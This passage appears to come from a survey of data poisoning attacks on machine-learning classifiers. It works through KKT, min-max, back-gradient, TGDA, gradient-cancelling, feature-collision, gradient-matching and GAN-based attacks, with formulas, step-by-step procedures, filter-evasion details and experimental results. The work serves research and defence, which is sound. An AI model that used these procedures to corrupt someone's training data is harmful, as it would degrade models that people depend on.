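Σ ∇ℓ(θ*; *x*, *y*) + Σ ∇ℓ(θ*; *x̃*, *ỹ*) = 0,

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of one example's loss with respect to the weights, the left sum covers the clean examples and the right sum the poisoned ones. (A penalty on large weights adds a term of its own.) Once the attacker has fixed θ*, the clean sum is a known list of numbers. The poisoned examples have to add up to its negative, and no retraining is necessary to check whether they do.

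Suppose the attacker in the one-feature example wants θ* = −0.01. The clean gradients at that value add up to 400 × (−0.01) − 200 = −204, so the poisoned points must contribute +204. A point at *v* with label +1 contributes −0.01*v*² − *v*. Ten such points must contribute 20.4 each, which they do if placed at −28.6. Five such points can't reach the target, because each would have to contribute 40.8 and a point with this label can contribute at most 25, wherever it is placed.

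The attacker minimises the squared length of the total gradient, which reaches zero if the target is attainable. With the hinge loss, this problem is convex once the attacker fixes the number of poisoned examples in each class, because each poisoned example's gradient is then −*ỹx̃*. Standard solvers find the optimum, and the attacker repeats the calculation for different class proportions.

The attacker still needs target parameters that cause many errors but fit the clean data fairly well. If they fit it poorly, a small number of poisoned examples can't make them the best fit overall. Koh and colleagues find candidates with a heuristic. They train a classifier on the clean data, pick the test examples that it fits worst, flip their labels, add several copies of them to the clean data and train again. They use the resulting weights as the target parameters and discard the flipped examples.

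The method flips the labels of examples that the clean classifier fits badly, because flipping the label of an example it gets wrong produces one it gets right. The flipped examples therefore conflict little with the clean data, which limits how badly the target parameters can fit that data. The target parameters have the lowest total loss on the clean and flipped examples together, so their total can't exceed the clean classifier's. Their average loss on the clean data is therefore higher than the clean classifier's by at most the clean classifier's average loss on the flipped examples, multiplied by the ratio of flipped to clean examples. If there is one flipped example for every ten clean ones and the clean classifier's average loss on the flipped examples is 0.5, the increase is at most 0.05.

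The attacker generates many candidate target weights by varying how badly fitted the examples must be and how many copies to add, then runs the attack for each candidate and keeps the best result. The defender's trained weights don't have to match the target exactly. Koh and colleagues found that an attack that fell short of very harmful target weights sometimes did more damage than one that reached less harmful ones.

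### The min-max attack

Steinhardt and colleagues avoided the bilevel problem in another way, by changing what the attacker maximises. If future inputs resemble the clean training data, the loss on the clean data is a fair estimate of the loss on future inputs. Losses are never negative, so adding the poisoned examples' loss can only make the total larger. The attacker can therefore try to maximise the loss on the combined training data, which is an upper limit on the quantity of interest. The attacker and the defender now compete over a single function, which one maximises and the other minimises. For convex losses, the order of the two steps doesn't matter, and the problem becomes

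minimise over θ: (clean loss at θ) + ε · (highest loss of any feasible example at θ), plus the penalty on large weights.

This problem is convex, and the attacker solves it by repeatedly finding the feasible example that the current weights fit worst, then adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the loss on the clean data and that example. After a warm-up period, the attacker keeps each example found, and these examples form the poisoned set. For a linear classifier, finding the worst-fitted example is an easy convex problem for each label. In the one-feature example, the loss at θ = 0.5 for a point labelled +1 is 128 at −30 and 98 at +30. Comparing the two ends therefore leads the attacker to choose −30, which a search starting at 3 would never reach.

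This method's weakness is that it uses the combined loss on clean and poisoned examples as a substitute for the loss on ordinary inputs. With a small budget, the defender's best response may be to ignore the poisoned examples and fit the clean data well. The combined loss is then high because the poisoned examples fit badly, but ordinary inputs are barely affected. Koh and colleagues corrected this by allowing only examples that have a low loss under a set of target parameters. These examples pull the defender towards weights that can fit them, and they are harder to filter out by their loss.

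The min-max attack handles many classes more easily than the KKT attack does, because it chooses the label of each example as it goes. An attacker using the KKT method on ten classes may need 90 distinct points and would have to search for a way to divide the budget among them. With ε = 0.03, Koh and colleagues used the min-max attack to raise the error of a ten-class digit classifier from 7.5% to at least 13.7% against the filters they tried. The min-max attack works only for indiscriminate goals, because the clean training loss is a poor guide to the loss on one chosen input. The influence and KKT attacks can use any held-out set, so they also work for targeted attacks.

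### Adding points one at a time

The KKT attack gives no assurance that the defender will end up near the target parameters, and the attacker has to fix the number of insertions beforehand. Suya and colleagues designed an attack without these drawbacks. It starts from the clean data and repeats three steps:

1. Train the classifier on the clean data and the poisoned examples chosen so far.
2. Find the example whose loss under the current weights exceeds its loss under the target parameters by the most.
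3. Insert that example.

Each inserted example has a high loss under the current classifier and a low loss under the target classifier, so fitting it moves the weights towards the target. The loss gap in step 2 also measures how far the current classifier is from the target. When no possible example has a much higher loss under the current classifier than under the target, the two behave almost alike, and the attacker can stop.

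Suya and colleagues prove that within *T* insertions this gap falls to at most

(*R*(*T*) + *L*(θ*; *D*) − *L*(θ_c; *D*)) / (γ*T*).

Here θ_c denotes the parameters learned from the clean data alone, *L* is the total loss over the clean data, and γ is a constant that depends on the target and the task. *R*(*T*) is the regret, a term from online learning, where a learner chooses weights before seeing each new example. Regret is the extra loss the learner accumulates compared with the best fixed weights in hindsight. Under the paper's conditions, it grows only as fast as log *T*, while the denominator grows in proportion to *T*, so the gap shrinks to zero. (The paper's abstract gives a slower rate, proportional to 1/√*T*.) The formula also confirms that target parameters are easier to reach if they fit the clean data well.

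The proof requires a convex loss, suitable regularisation and a target that some set of training data could produce. It does not show whether the target is a good choice. Suya and colleagues took their targets from the heuristic of Koh and colleagues, and also derived a minimum number of insertions for any given target.

In experiments on census data, the attacker wanted the classifier to give the wrong income label to everyone in one of three subpopulations. Classifiers trained on clean data labeled every member correctly. With budgets between 10% and 16%, the new attack reduced accuracy on each group to 0.5% or less for an SVM and 0.6% or less for logistic regression. With the same number of insertions, the KKT attack left the SVM with between 7% and 20% accuracy. It was much less effective on logistic regression, leaving accuracies of 24%, 96% and 60%, because its optimization problem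 is not convex with logistic loss.

The comparison favours the new attack somewhat, since its own stopping rule set the number of insertions. With fewer insertions, the KKT attack sometimes did better, and the two raised an SVM's overall error by about the same amount. Retraining after every insertion is slow, but the attacker can add two copies of each example at a time. On one digit dataset, this roughly halved the running time and lowered the success rate by at most 0.7%.

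### Cost and missing knowledge

Koh and colleagues timed three of these attacks in their spam experiment, which had filters in place and a test error of about 3% before poisoning. The last column shows the results when the attacker didn't have the test set and maximised the loss on the clean training data.

| Attack | Time to reach 17% error | Test error, test set known | Test error, test set unknown |
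|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 286 minutes | 18.3% | 10.9% |
| KKT | 27 seconds | 22.6% | 16.5% |
| Min-max | 28 minutes | 23.7% | 19.0% |

The influence attack was the slowest, even though it was the only one that used a graphics processor. Its effectiveness also fell the most without the test set, presumably because it fits its examples closely to that set, while the KKT and min-max attacks use it mainly to find target parameters. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes heuristic attacks as an appealing alternative for attackers who lack the computing resources for any of these calculations.

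All these attacks assume that the attacker has the clean training data and knows the loss function and penalty strength. Biggio and colleagues suggest that an attacker who lacks the training data can use similar data instead. Koh and colleagues expect this to work for large datasets because their attacks depend on the clean data mainly through its average gradient. Neither paper reports a test of this substitution.

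Koh and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker makes wrong assumptions about the model. They computed attacks for an SVM and used them against logistic regression and against an SVM whose training stopped after one pass through the data. The attacks kept most of their effect unless the defender removed examples with a high loss. That filter depends on the weights the defender learns, so an attacker who guesses the model wrongly can't be sure of passing it. Results differed more between attacks when the defender used a penalty ten times weaker than the attacker had assumed. Against a filter based on distance, the error from the influence attack fell below 10%, while the min-max attack still produced 22%.

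A stronger penalty generally made the attacks more damaging in these tests. It limits how closely the classifier can fit the data, so fitting the poisoned examples lowers accuracy on the clean ones more. Koh and colleagues say that Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) found the opposite in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, where attacks on image classifiers did more damage when the penalty was weak. At least two differences between the experiments could explain this. Demontis and colleagues used no filters, and they had few training images relative to the number of features, for example 500 images of digits with 784 pixels each. A classifier with so little data and a weak penalty can fit individual points closely, including poisoned ones. A defender therefore can't count on a stronger penalty for protection. Demontis and colleagues identify two main influences on whether an attack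 transfers from a surrogate model to the victim's model, which are the victim model's own vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity.

### How close the attacks come to the worst case

Even after an attack finds a damaging set of examples, a worse set may exist. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, tried to find the worst set by solving the problem exactly. Their attacker chooses the features of the poisoned examples, with labels fixed in advance, to maximise the loss on the clean training data.

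Logistic regression with a penalty has exactly one solution, the point where the gradient is zero, so an attacker can replace the training step with an equation that sets the gradient to zero. This turns two nested problems into one. The new problem is hard to bound because the equation contains the sigmoid, the S-shaped function that logistic regression uses to turn scores into probabilities. The attacker therefore replaces each sigmoid value with a free variable and adds a single convex inequality that holds only if every variable equals the sigmoid value it replaced. The only non-convex parts left are products of two variables. A solver can handle these by repeatedly dividing the variables' ranges into smaller pieces and calculating an upper limit on the damage within each piece.

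Costa and colleagues tried four versions of the calculation on eight datasets, with four budgets from 5% to 20%. None of the 128 runs proved within an hour that it had found the worst attack, even on the smallest dataset, which had about 64 training examples. The new formulation gave tighter upper limits on the loss an attack could cause than the direct one. On a spam dataset with a 5% budget, the limit was at most 6% above the loss from the best attack found, so there was little room for a stronger one. On a breast cancer dataset with the same budget, the limit was 62% above the loss from the best attack found, so a much stronger attack may exist. Ridge regression, a method for predicting numbers, has proved similarly difficult. According to Costa and colleagues, Guedes-Ayala and colleagues could solve only toy examples exactly in a 2025 study.

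Ordinary uphill searches from five random starting points took less than a second on average for seven of the eight datasets, and up to about 70 seconds for the spam data. They did serious damage on some datasets and little on others. With a 5% budget, accuracy fell by 26 percentage points on the spam data, 13 on a set of banknote measurements and 1.4 on the breast cancer data. With a 20% budget, it fell by 27, 29 and 10 points, respectively. The defender's only filter limited each feature to the range of the clean data.

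The spam results show the same gap between loss and error as the one-feature example. Raising the budget from 5% to 20% increased the loss on the clean training data by about 10%, but accuracy on new emails hardly fell further. So even an attack proven to achieve the highest possible loss may not cause the most errors.

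## Computing poisoned examples for neural networks

A neural network passes an input through several layers, each computing new features from the previous layer's output. Only the last layer works like the linear classifiers of the previous section. The attacker still faces a bilevel problem, but the calculations that made it manageable for linear classifiers rely on properties that neural networks don't have.

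### Why the linear methods don't carry over

With a suitable penalty, a linear classifier's training loss has one lowest point, so the data alone determine the weights, but a neural network's loss has many low points. Even a network with a single hidden layer of ten units has 3,628,800 equivalent versions of each solution, because reordering the units along with their connections changes the weights but not the output. Other low points give networks that classify some inputs differently. The low point the defender reaches depends on the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. Attacks on linear classifiers replace the training step with the condition that the loss gradient is zero. For a network, many sets of weights meet that condition, and the attacker can't tell which of them the defender will get.

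The influence formula also requires inverting the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which takes memory proportional to the square of the number of weights and time proportional to the cube. In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues (2017) attacked a digit classifier with more than 450,000 weights, which is small for a network. Its Hessian would have about 200 billion entries and fill some 800 gigabytes. An attacker can avoid storing the matrix by calculating only its product with a vector, which takes two gradients, one at the current weights and one at weights shifted slightly along the vector. But the formula still assumes that training has brought the gradient very close to zero, and network training usually stops well before that.

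The third difficulty is that the defender trains a new network on the combined data, so examples that would mislead the existing network may have no effect on the new one. Lu and colleagues measured this in their 2022 experiments on MNIST. When they computed poisoned examples against a fixed network, retraining on them lowered a three-layer network's accuracy by 0.02 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 1.50 points when they instead simulated 20 steps of the defender's training after each step of the attack.

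### Back-gradient optimisation

Muñoz-González and colleagues replaced the condition for a perfect solution with the training steps themselves. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, updates the weights *w* by

*w*ₜ₊₁ = *w*ₜ − η∇ℒ(*w*ₜ),

where ℒ is the training loss, including the poisoned example, and η is the step size. Each update is a smooth function of the poisoned example, so the weights after *T* updates are too. The chain rule then gives the effect of moving the example on the held-out loss, whether or not training has finished.

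Applying the chain rule in the usual way would mean storing the weights from every step. Back-gradient optimisation saves this memory by running the training backwards:

1. Copy a clean example, give it another label, and train for *T* steps with it included.
2. Calculate how the held-out loss depends on the final weights.
3. Go back one step. Calculate how the poisoned example affected that update, and add its effect on the held-out loss to a running total.
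4. Undo the update by adding back the gradient that gradient descent subtracted, and repeat step 3 until reaching the start of training.
5. Move the example in the direction given by the total, return it to the feasible set if necessary, and train again.

In the one-feature example from the previous section, ten training steps are enough to determine that the attacker should move the poisoned points left. With ten poisoned points at −1, the influence formula gave a gradient of about −0.0003 per point. If training starts at θ = 0 with a step size of 0.1, the back-gradient is −0.0006 after ten steps, −0.0004 after twenty and −0.0003 after forty.

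The method works for any number of classes and can cause specific mistakes as well as raise the overall error. To make a classifier mistake 8s for 3s, Muñoz-González and colleagues relabelled held-out images of the digit 8 as 3 and computed poisoned examples that minimised the classifier's loss on those images. With a ten-class logistic regression classifier trained on 1,000 images, adding fewer than 4% poisoned examples raised the error on 8s from about 20% to 50%.

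Poisoning harmed a small network but had little effect on a larger one. On a spam dataset with 100 training emails, a network with ten hidden units reached an error of up to 25% when the attacker controlled 15% of the training data, compared with up to 30% for two linear classifiers. On a similarly small ransomware dataset, the network seemed as vulnerable as the linear classifiers. For the larger network, which classified images of the digits 1, 5 and 6, adding ten poisoned images to 1,000 clean ones raised the error slightly but not significantly. The same number raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%. Poisoned images computed against logistic regression had no effect on the network.

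Muñoz-González and colleagues called this last test a proof of concept and left a thorough evaluation to later work. One problem was that their method optimised one example at a time, holding the others fixed. In 2022, Lu and colleagues ran it on nearly the full MNIST training set, with a budget of 3%, to attack a convolutional network (a type that detects the same small patterns anywhere in an image). The attack took 2,153 hours, or about three months, and lowered the network's accuracy by about 0.1 points.

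### Total Gradient Descent Ascent

Lu and colleagues treated the bilevel problem as a Stackelberg game, an economic model in which a leader (here the attacker) moves first and a follower (the defender) responds. To anticipate the response, the attacker needs to know how the weights will change when the examples change.

The poisoned examples affect the held-out loss only by changing the trained weights, so the gradient of that loss with respect to the examples is zero when the weights are held fixed. Total Gradient Descent Ascent (TGDA) therefore uses the total derivative, which accounts for how the examples change the weights. Up to a constant factor, this derivative equals the −*g*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*M* used in the influence attack. The attacker computes *H*⁻¹*g* with the conjugate gradient method, which solves *Hv* = *g* through repeated Hessian-vector products, without building or inverting *H*.

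The method also computes all the poisoned examples together. The attacker trains a second network that turns clean images into poisoned ones, and adjusts that network's weights instead of the individual images. The full procedure has three stages:

1. Train the defender's network on the clean data, and train the attacker's network to reproduce clean images.
2. Alternate between the two players. The attacker's network takes one step up the total derivative, then the defender's network takes 20 ordinary training steps on the clean and poisoned data.
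3. Generate the final poisoned images, and train a new network from scratch on the combined data to measure the damage.

The labels don't change. The images poisoned against networks look much like the originals, partly because the attacker's network starts out by copying its input. Without that preparation, the images looked wrong, and the attack lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 0.41 points instead of 1.11.

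With ε = 3%, TGDA reduced the accuracy of the convolutional network on MNIST from 99.13% to 98.02%. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18, a widely used image network with 18 layers, from 94.95% to 89.41%. Both networks made more than twice as many errors as before. The attack on the convolutional network took 75 hours, and the one on ResNet-18 took 162 hours on eight graphics processors. The time doesn't grow with the number of inserted examples, because the attacker always adjusts a single generating network.

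Two variations confirm that anticipating the defender matters. When the defender moved first in the simulated game, the damage to the convolutional network fell from 1.11 to 0.47 points. When attacker and defender shared a single loss function, as in the min-max attack of the previous section, the network's accuracy rose by 0.42 points.

If the attacker doesn't know the defender's model, the choice of surrogate model affects how much damage the poisoned examples do. Examples computed against logistic regression lowered the convolutional network's performance by only 0.27 points. Examples computed against the convolutional network lowered logistic regression's performance by 3.22 points, slightly more than the 2.79-point drop from examples computed against logistic regression itself.

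### Gradient cancelling

An attacker can avoid simulating the defender's training by choosing the weights first, as in the KKT attack, and then constructing examples to match. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, extended this idea to networks with an attack called gradient cancelling. For target parameters *w*\*, the attacker minimises

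½‖*g*(*D*; *w*\*) + ε*g*(*D*ₚ; *w*\*)‖²,

where *g*(*D*; *w*\*) and *g*(*D*ₚ; *w*\*) are the average gradients of the loss over the clean and the poisoned examples. At zero, the clean and poisoned gradients cancel, as in the KKT attack.

The KKT attack took its target from a classifier trained on mislabelled examples. That works badly for networks, because mislabelled examples barely harm them. Gradient cancelling uses a different source of targets. The attacker takes a network trained on clean data and changes its weights directly to cause as many errors as possible, subject to a limit on the relative size of the change. Nobody could carry out this change by inserting data, at least not directly, but it gives the attacker a harmful network to aim for. The attack then runs as follows:

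1. Calculate the average gradient of the clean data at the target parameters. This never changes, so once is enough.
2. Take a random sample of clean examples as the starting point for the poisoned ones, and keep their labels.
3. Calculate the average gradient of the poisoned examples at the target parameters.
4. Change their features slightly to reduce the length of the combined gradient.
5. If the features have limits, return any example that exceeds them to the permitted range, then repeat from step 3.

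For step 4, the attacker needs the derivative *M* from the influence formula but not the Hessian. Automatic differentiation finds the product of *M* with a vector using about as much computation as an ordinary gradient.

The table shows the drop in accuracy at ε = 3%, in percentage points, after training a new network on the combined data. The last column shows the accuracy lost by the target, the network whose weights the attacker changed directly. TinyImageNet is a set of 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes.

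| Classifier and dataset | Clean accuracy | TGDA | Gradient cancelling | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35% | 2.79 | about 23 | 70.87 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 98.04% | 1.50 | 6.10 | 20.03 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13% | 1.11 | 9.55 | 24.78 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 5.54 | 13.73 | 21.69 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.65% | 4.42 | 13.22 | 24.77 |

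Gradient cancelling reduced accuracy more than TGDA did in every case. The drop was nearly nine times as large for the convolutional network and two and a half times as large for ResNet-18. Gradient cancelling raised ResNet-18's error from about 5% to nearly 19%.

Part of this gain comes from images with impossible pixel values. When the attacker had to keep pixels within the range found in the clean data, the damage on MNIST fell from 9.55 to 5.87 points for the convolutional network and from 6.10 to 3.25 for the three-layer network. Both figures are still well above TGDA's. A defender who checks pixel ranges would limit the attacker to this weaker version of the attack. The results for ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 presumably also depend in part on impossible pixel values.

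A combined gradient of zero means that training can stop at the target, but training from random weights may end somewhere else. The evidence that networks move towards the target is therefore experimental. Some targets also can't be reached below a minimum share of poisoned data.

### Feature collision

Suppose a targeted attacker wants a particular photograph of a plane, *t*, classified as a frog. In feature collision, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2018, the attacker starts from a photograph of a frog, *b*, and changes its pixels slightly until the network's last layer receives nearly the same features as it does for the plane. Writing φ(*x*) for those features, the attacker looks for an image *x* that minimises

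‖φ(*x*) − φ(*t*)‖² + β‖*x* − *b*‖².

The first term moves the image closer to the airplane in feature space, and the second keeps it looking like the original frog. The constant β sets the balance between the two terms. The attacker inserts the resulting image with the label "frog", which looks correct to anyone who checks.

This works best when the defender fine-tunes a network that someone else has already trained. In the simplest form, the defender freezes all the earlier layers and trains only a new last layer, which is a linear classifier on fixed features. If the altered frog and the plane have identical features, they always receive the same score, so a last layer that classifies the altered frog as a frog must also classify the plane as a frog.

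Fitting the label usually reduces accuracy on other images only slightly. For example, a two-class last layer might give the plane a score of −2, where positive scores mean frog. The smallest change in the weights that raises this score to +1 is a multiple of φ(*t*). This change raises another image's score by only 0.3 if that image's features have the same length as the plane's and a cosine similarity of 0.1 with them. When there are hundreds of features, most images' features have little similarity to those of any particular image, so few other predictions change.

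When the defender trains from scratch, φ is no longer fixed, because the new network learns its own features. The altered image may then no longer collide with the plane. It still has most of the pixels of a frog, so the network can fit its label using the features it uses for other frogs, without moving the plane across the boundary. Fine-tuning every layer falls between these cases, since the features start out as the attacker expects and then drift. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore tested feature collision only on a frozen network with a new last layer, and used another attack, gradient matching, for training from scratch.

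### Gradient matching

Geiping and colleagues introduced gradient matching in 2021. Instead of giving a poisoned image the same features as the target, the attacker gives it the same effect on training. Let *g*ₜ be the gradient of the loss for the plane with the label "frog". A defender who trained on that mislabelled plane would move the weights along −*g*ₜ. The attacker can't insert it without an obviously wrong label, so they alter several frog photographs until their combined gradient, *g*ₚ, points the same way. The objective is to minimise

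1 − cos(*g*ₜ, *g*ₚ),

with a limit on how much any pixel can change. The attacker calculates both gradients at the weights of a network already trained on clean data, so this attack doesn't simulate retraining.

If the defender takes a small gradient step of size η on the poisoned images, the loss for labeling the plane a frog changes by about −η*g*ₜᵀ*g*ₚ. When the gradients are aligned, this change is negative, so training on the altered frogs also teaches the network to label the plane a frog. Measuring only the angle between the gradients ignores their length, so the attack needs enough images or steps for the effect to build up.

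Feature collision and gradient matching are closely related. In the last layer, an example's gradient depends only on its features, its label and the network's current predictions. Two images with identical features and the same label therefore have identical last-layer gradients, so feature collision matches gradients in that layer. No other gradients matter when the defender trains only the last layer. When the defender trains every layer, the gradients in earlier layers matter too, and they depend on the pixels. Gradient matching includes these gradients, so it is more likely to work when the defender trains from scratch, although it matches them at one set of weights and the defender's network passes through many others.

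Xu and colleagues tested how often the attack survives when networks are trained from different random weights. They attacked 100 plane images from CIFAR-10, targeting each of the nine other labels, with 1% of the training set poisoned. For each of these 900 attacks, they trained eight networks. The wrong label appeared in 78.94% of cases on average. About 59% of the attacks succeeded with all eight networks, but 17% succeeded with three or fewer.

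The average therefore depends heavily on which images the attacker picks. Xu and colleagues found that the images hardest to get misclassified were those that networks trained on clean data classified correctly from early in training, regardless of their random initialization. For some labels, the average success rate on such images was 47.28%, compared with 93.83% for images whose predicted class kept changing during clean training. An attacker who would accept any of several images can beat the average by choosing an easier one, but the average is an unreliable guide for an attacker who wants one particular image misclassified. These are white-box results, and Xu and colleagues note that attacks computed on a surrogate model perform much worse.

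In these experiments, the poisoned images replaced 500 of the 50,000 clean ones. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026), which still uses feature collision and gradient matching as standard tests, also models the attacker as replacing images. An attacker who only inserts examples would leave the 500 original frogs in the training set. This should make little difference, because the originals have the same label as the altered copies and don't contradict them. Most of the resistance to the attack comes from correctly labelled planes, which remain in the training set either way.

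### Do deep networks resist indiscriminate insertion?

A few hundred altered training images can often change one prediction, but the first attacks on overall accuracy barely affected deep networks. Zhao and colleagues point out that large networks can memorise unusual or poisoned examples without losing much accuracy on ordinary ones. That would explain both results, because a network that stores a poisoned example as an exception can get one input wrong while its general rule, and so most of its other predictions, stay the same.

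Networks seem to resist scattered mislabelled examples. In 2022, Lu and colleagues inserted as many mislabelled digits as there were clean ones, a budget of 100%, and the two MNIST networks lost only about 0.1 points of accuracy. This is surprising because a classifier that learned the exact label proportions would give right and wrong labels about equal probability. The result is good evidence that the crudest attacks have little effect, but an attacker who computes the examples isn't limited to those attacks.

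The damage done by a weak attack is only a lower bound on the damage that poisoning can do. Gradient cancelling, for example, reduced accuracy more than TGDA did on the same networks and datasets with the same budget. It also changed which network appeared more vulnerable. Lu and colleagues had concluded that the convolutional network's design was more robust because it lost less accuracy than the three-layer network under TGDA, but it lost more under gradient cancelling.

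TGDA changed the convolutional network's weights by 74%, relative to their original size, and lowered its accuracy by 1.11 points. Changing the weights directly by only 50%, in a way chosen to do harm, lowered accuracy by 24.78 points. Much more harmful weights therefore lay closer to the clean ones than the weights TGDA reached. Direct changes of 50% lowered accuracy by 20 to 25 points for logistic regression, the three-layer network and the convolutional network, so the deeper networks' weights were no harder to corrupt than the linear classifier's.

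It is less clear whether training on inserted data can reach such weights at a small budget. Gradient cancelling lowered accuracy by about 23 points for logistic regression and under 10 for the convolutional network, but these drops are not directly comparable because the attacker aimed at a far more harmful target for logistic regression. The attack achieved 32% of the target's damage for logistic regression, 30% for the three-layer network, 39% for the convolutional network, 53% for ResNet-34 and 63% for ResNet-18. By this measure, the deep networks were no more resistant than the linear classifier. The comparison is rough, though, because the targets and datasets differed and a more harmful target is harder to reach.

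The low figures from 2017 and 2022 are therefore due in large part to the attacks' limitations. In 2023, Lu and colleagues themselves described existing attacks as "under-optimized". Costa and colleagues could give an upper limit on the damage for logistic regression, but none of these experiments gives one for neural networks, so it is unknown how well the networks would resist the best possible attack. The minimum budget for a given target doesn't provide a limit either. It can rule out particular harmful weights, but others may need fewer insertions.

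The newer studies don't settle the matter. Xu et al. and Han et al. examine attacks on chosen images or triggers, which are designed to leave overall accuracy unchanged. The largest network in the indiscriminate experiments, ResNet-34, is small by current standards. A larger network might memorise poisoned examples more easily and so stay accurate on everything else, but it also has more weights through which an attacker could do harm. We can't tell from these experiments which effect would be stronger.

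## Poisoned examples produced by generative models

Optimising poisoned examples one at a time can take months, as it did with back-gradient optimisation. A generative model produces new examples that resemble its training data. The attacker does most of the work once, by training or steering the model, and can then produce as many examples as the budget allows. TGDA already used a generating network in this way. Optimised points also often end up far from genuine data, where filters catch them. A generative model can produce more realistic examples because it can learn what genuine data look like.

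### An autoencoder instead of a pixel-by-pixel search

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Poisoning Attack Method against Neural Networks*, measured how much time a generator saves. In their baseline, the attacker finds the best direction in which to change an image by testing each pixel value separately. The attacker changes the value slightly, updates the target network on the changed image, and measures the loss on genuine images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so each step takes thousands of updates.

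The faster method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into fewer numbers and then reconstructs it. The attacker passes a mislabelled image through the autoencoder and updates the target network once on the output. The attacker then adjusts the autoencoder using the target's gradients on genuine images and the change in loss since the previous round.

When the loss was measured on 1,000 genuine images, the autoencoder took 14 seconds to produce a poisoned CIFAR-10 image and the baseline took 3,448 seconds, 239 times as long. On MNIST, with ten genuine images, both took about four seconds. Either method reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71% to about 21%. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 97% to 17% with the autoencoder and to 9% with the baseline.

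These drops are much larger than any in the previous section, but the experiment was much easier for the attacker. The attacker knew the network's exact weights, and the network updated itself on a single poisoned example with no clean examples in the same update. In one MNIST test, the starting image lowered accuracy to about 70% before any optimisation, whereas scattered mislabelled digits barely harm a network trained from scratch on all the data. The experiment is therefore good evidence of the method's speed but not of the damage it would do. The method also does nothing to keep the examples plausible, and on MNIST their high loss clearly separated them from normal ones.

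### A generator, a discriminator and a classifier

Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019), in *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*, added control over realism. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator *G* turns random numbers *z* into examples, and the discriminator *D* estimates the probability that an example is genuine. As the discriminator gets better at telling them apart, the generator has to produce more realistic examples. The attack, called pGAN, adds a third network, a classifier *C* that stands in for the defender's. The three networks train on the objective

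min over *G*, max over *D* and *C*: α*V*(*D*, *G*) + (1 − α)*W*(*C*, *G*),

where

*V* = mean of log *D*(*x*) on genuine examples + mean of log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*))) on generated ones,

*W* = −[λ · (mean loss on generated examples) + (1 − λ) · (mean loss on genuine examples)].

*V* is the usual GAN objective, restricted to the class that the poisoned examples are labelled as. *W* is the classifier's training loss with its sign reversed, and λ is the poisoned share of the training data. Training the classifier to fit the combined data maximises *W*, while the generator minimises *W* by producing examples that the classifier fits badly.

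Like the min-max attack on linear classifiers, pGAN uses the loss on the combined data as a substitute for the loss on ordinary inputs, and it has the same weakness.

The weight α sets the balance between realism and damage. Suppose the generator could produce either of two images labelled 5. The discriminator gives the first a 50% chance of being genuine, and the classifier's loss on it is only 0.1. The second looks more like a 3, so the discriminator gives it a 10% chance, and the loss is 2.3. Training favours the image with the lower value of α log(1 − *D*) − (1 − α) · loss. With α = 0.9, the values are −0.63 and −0.32, which favours the realistic image. With α = 0.5, they are −0.40 and −1.20, which favours the harmful one. The switch happens at an α of about 0.79. At α = 1, pGAN is an ordinary GAN, and at α = 0 the generator is not trained for realism at all.

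In the MNIST and clothing experiments below, the discriminator and classifier each took four training steps for every generator step. Muñoz-González and colleagues found that small values of λ, which the attacker chooses, produced weak attacks because the generator was then trained mainly for realism. They recommend a large λ even for an attacker who plans to insert only a few examples.

The first test of pGAN used two overlapping clouds of points, with logistic regression as the classifier. At α = 1 the poisoned points matched the genuine points of their labelled class. At lower values they moved towards the region where the classes overlap, and at α = 0 they lay far from it. Inserting eight poisoned points among 40 clean ones was very effective at α = 0 but had very little effect when α was above zero, so making the points realistic removed most of the damage in this simple problem.

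One image test used the digits 3 and 5 from MNIST, with the poisoned images labelled 5, and another used sneakers and ankle boots from a set of clothing pictures. Many of the generated digits combined features of a 3 and a 5, and the generated boots looked like high-top sneakers or low-cut boots. With α = 0.1 and 40% of the training data poisoned, the classifier's error on the digits rose from 2.5% to more than 12%. The clothing classifier was harder to damage, although its error without poisoning was higher, at 4.75%.

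The poisoned images in these two tests replaced genuine ones from the same class. Each class had 500 training images, so a 40% share meant that 400 of the 500 images labelled 5 were poisoned. An attacker who could only insert examples would leave all 500 genuine 5s in the training set, so the same number of poisoned images would probably do less damage.

A filter based on distance to neighbouring examples rejected a smaller proportion of the generated images than of the real ones when α was 0.1 or more. The generator tends to avoid the unusual examples that real data always contain.

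Muñoz-González and colleagues also found that pGAN did more damage than a simple rule that relabels the 3s closest to the average 5, or the reverse, to make the wrong labels harder to notice. But they concede that ordinary label flipping would probably do more damage than pGAN against a defender with no filter. They didn't compare pGAN with back-gradient optimisation, which was too slow for networks and datasets of this size, so the experiments don't show how much damage an attacker gives up by using a generator.

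With all ten digits and 10,000 training images, a 4% poisoned share raised the proportion of 3s misread as 5s from 1.1% to 13.1%, while the overall error rose only slightly. That share is about 400 images, and the dataset has roughly 1,000 of each digit, so the attacker still needed to control a large part of one class. In the two-digit problem, a fixed 20% share did less damage as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 images.

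### Steering a diffusion model

A targeted attacker needs fewer images, but each one has to be more effective. Gradient matching usually starts from random photographs and changes their pixels within a fixed limit, so its success depends on how useful those photographs are. In *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*, Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024) generate better starting images.

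A diffusion model produces an image by starting with random noise and removing a little of it at each step. Its network estimates the noise in the current image, which also gives an estimate of the finished image. Guidance changes the result by adding a correction to each noise estimate:

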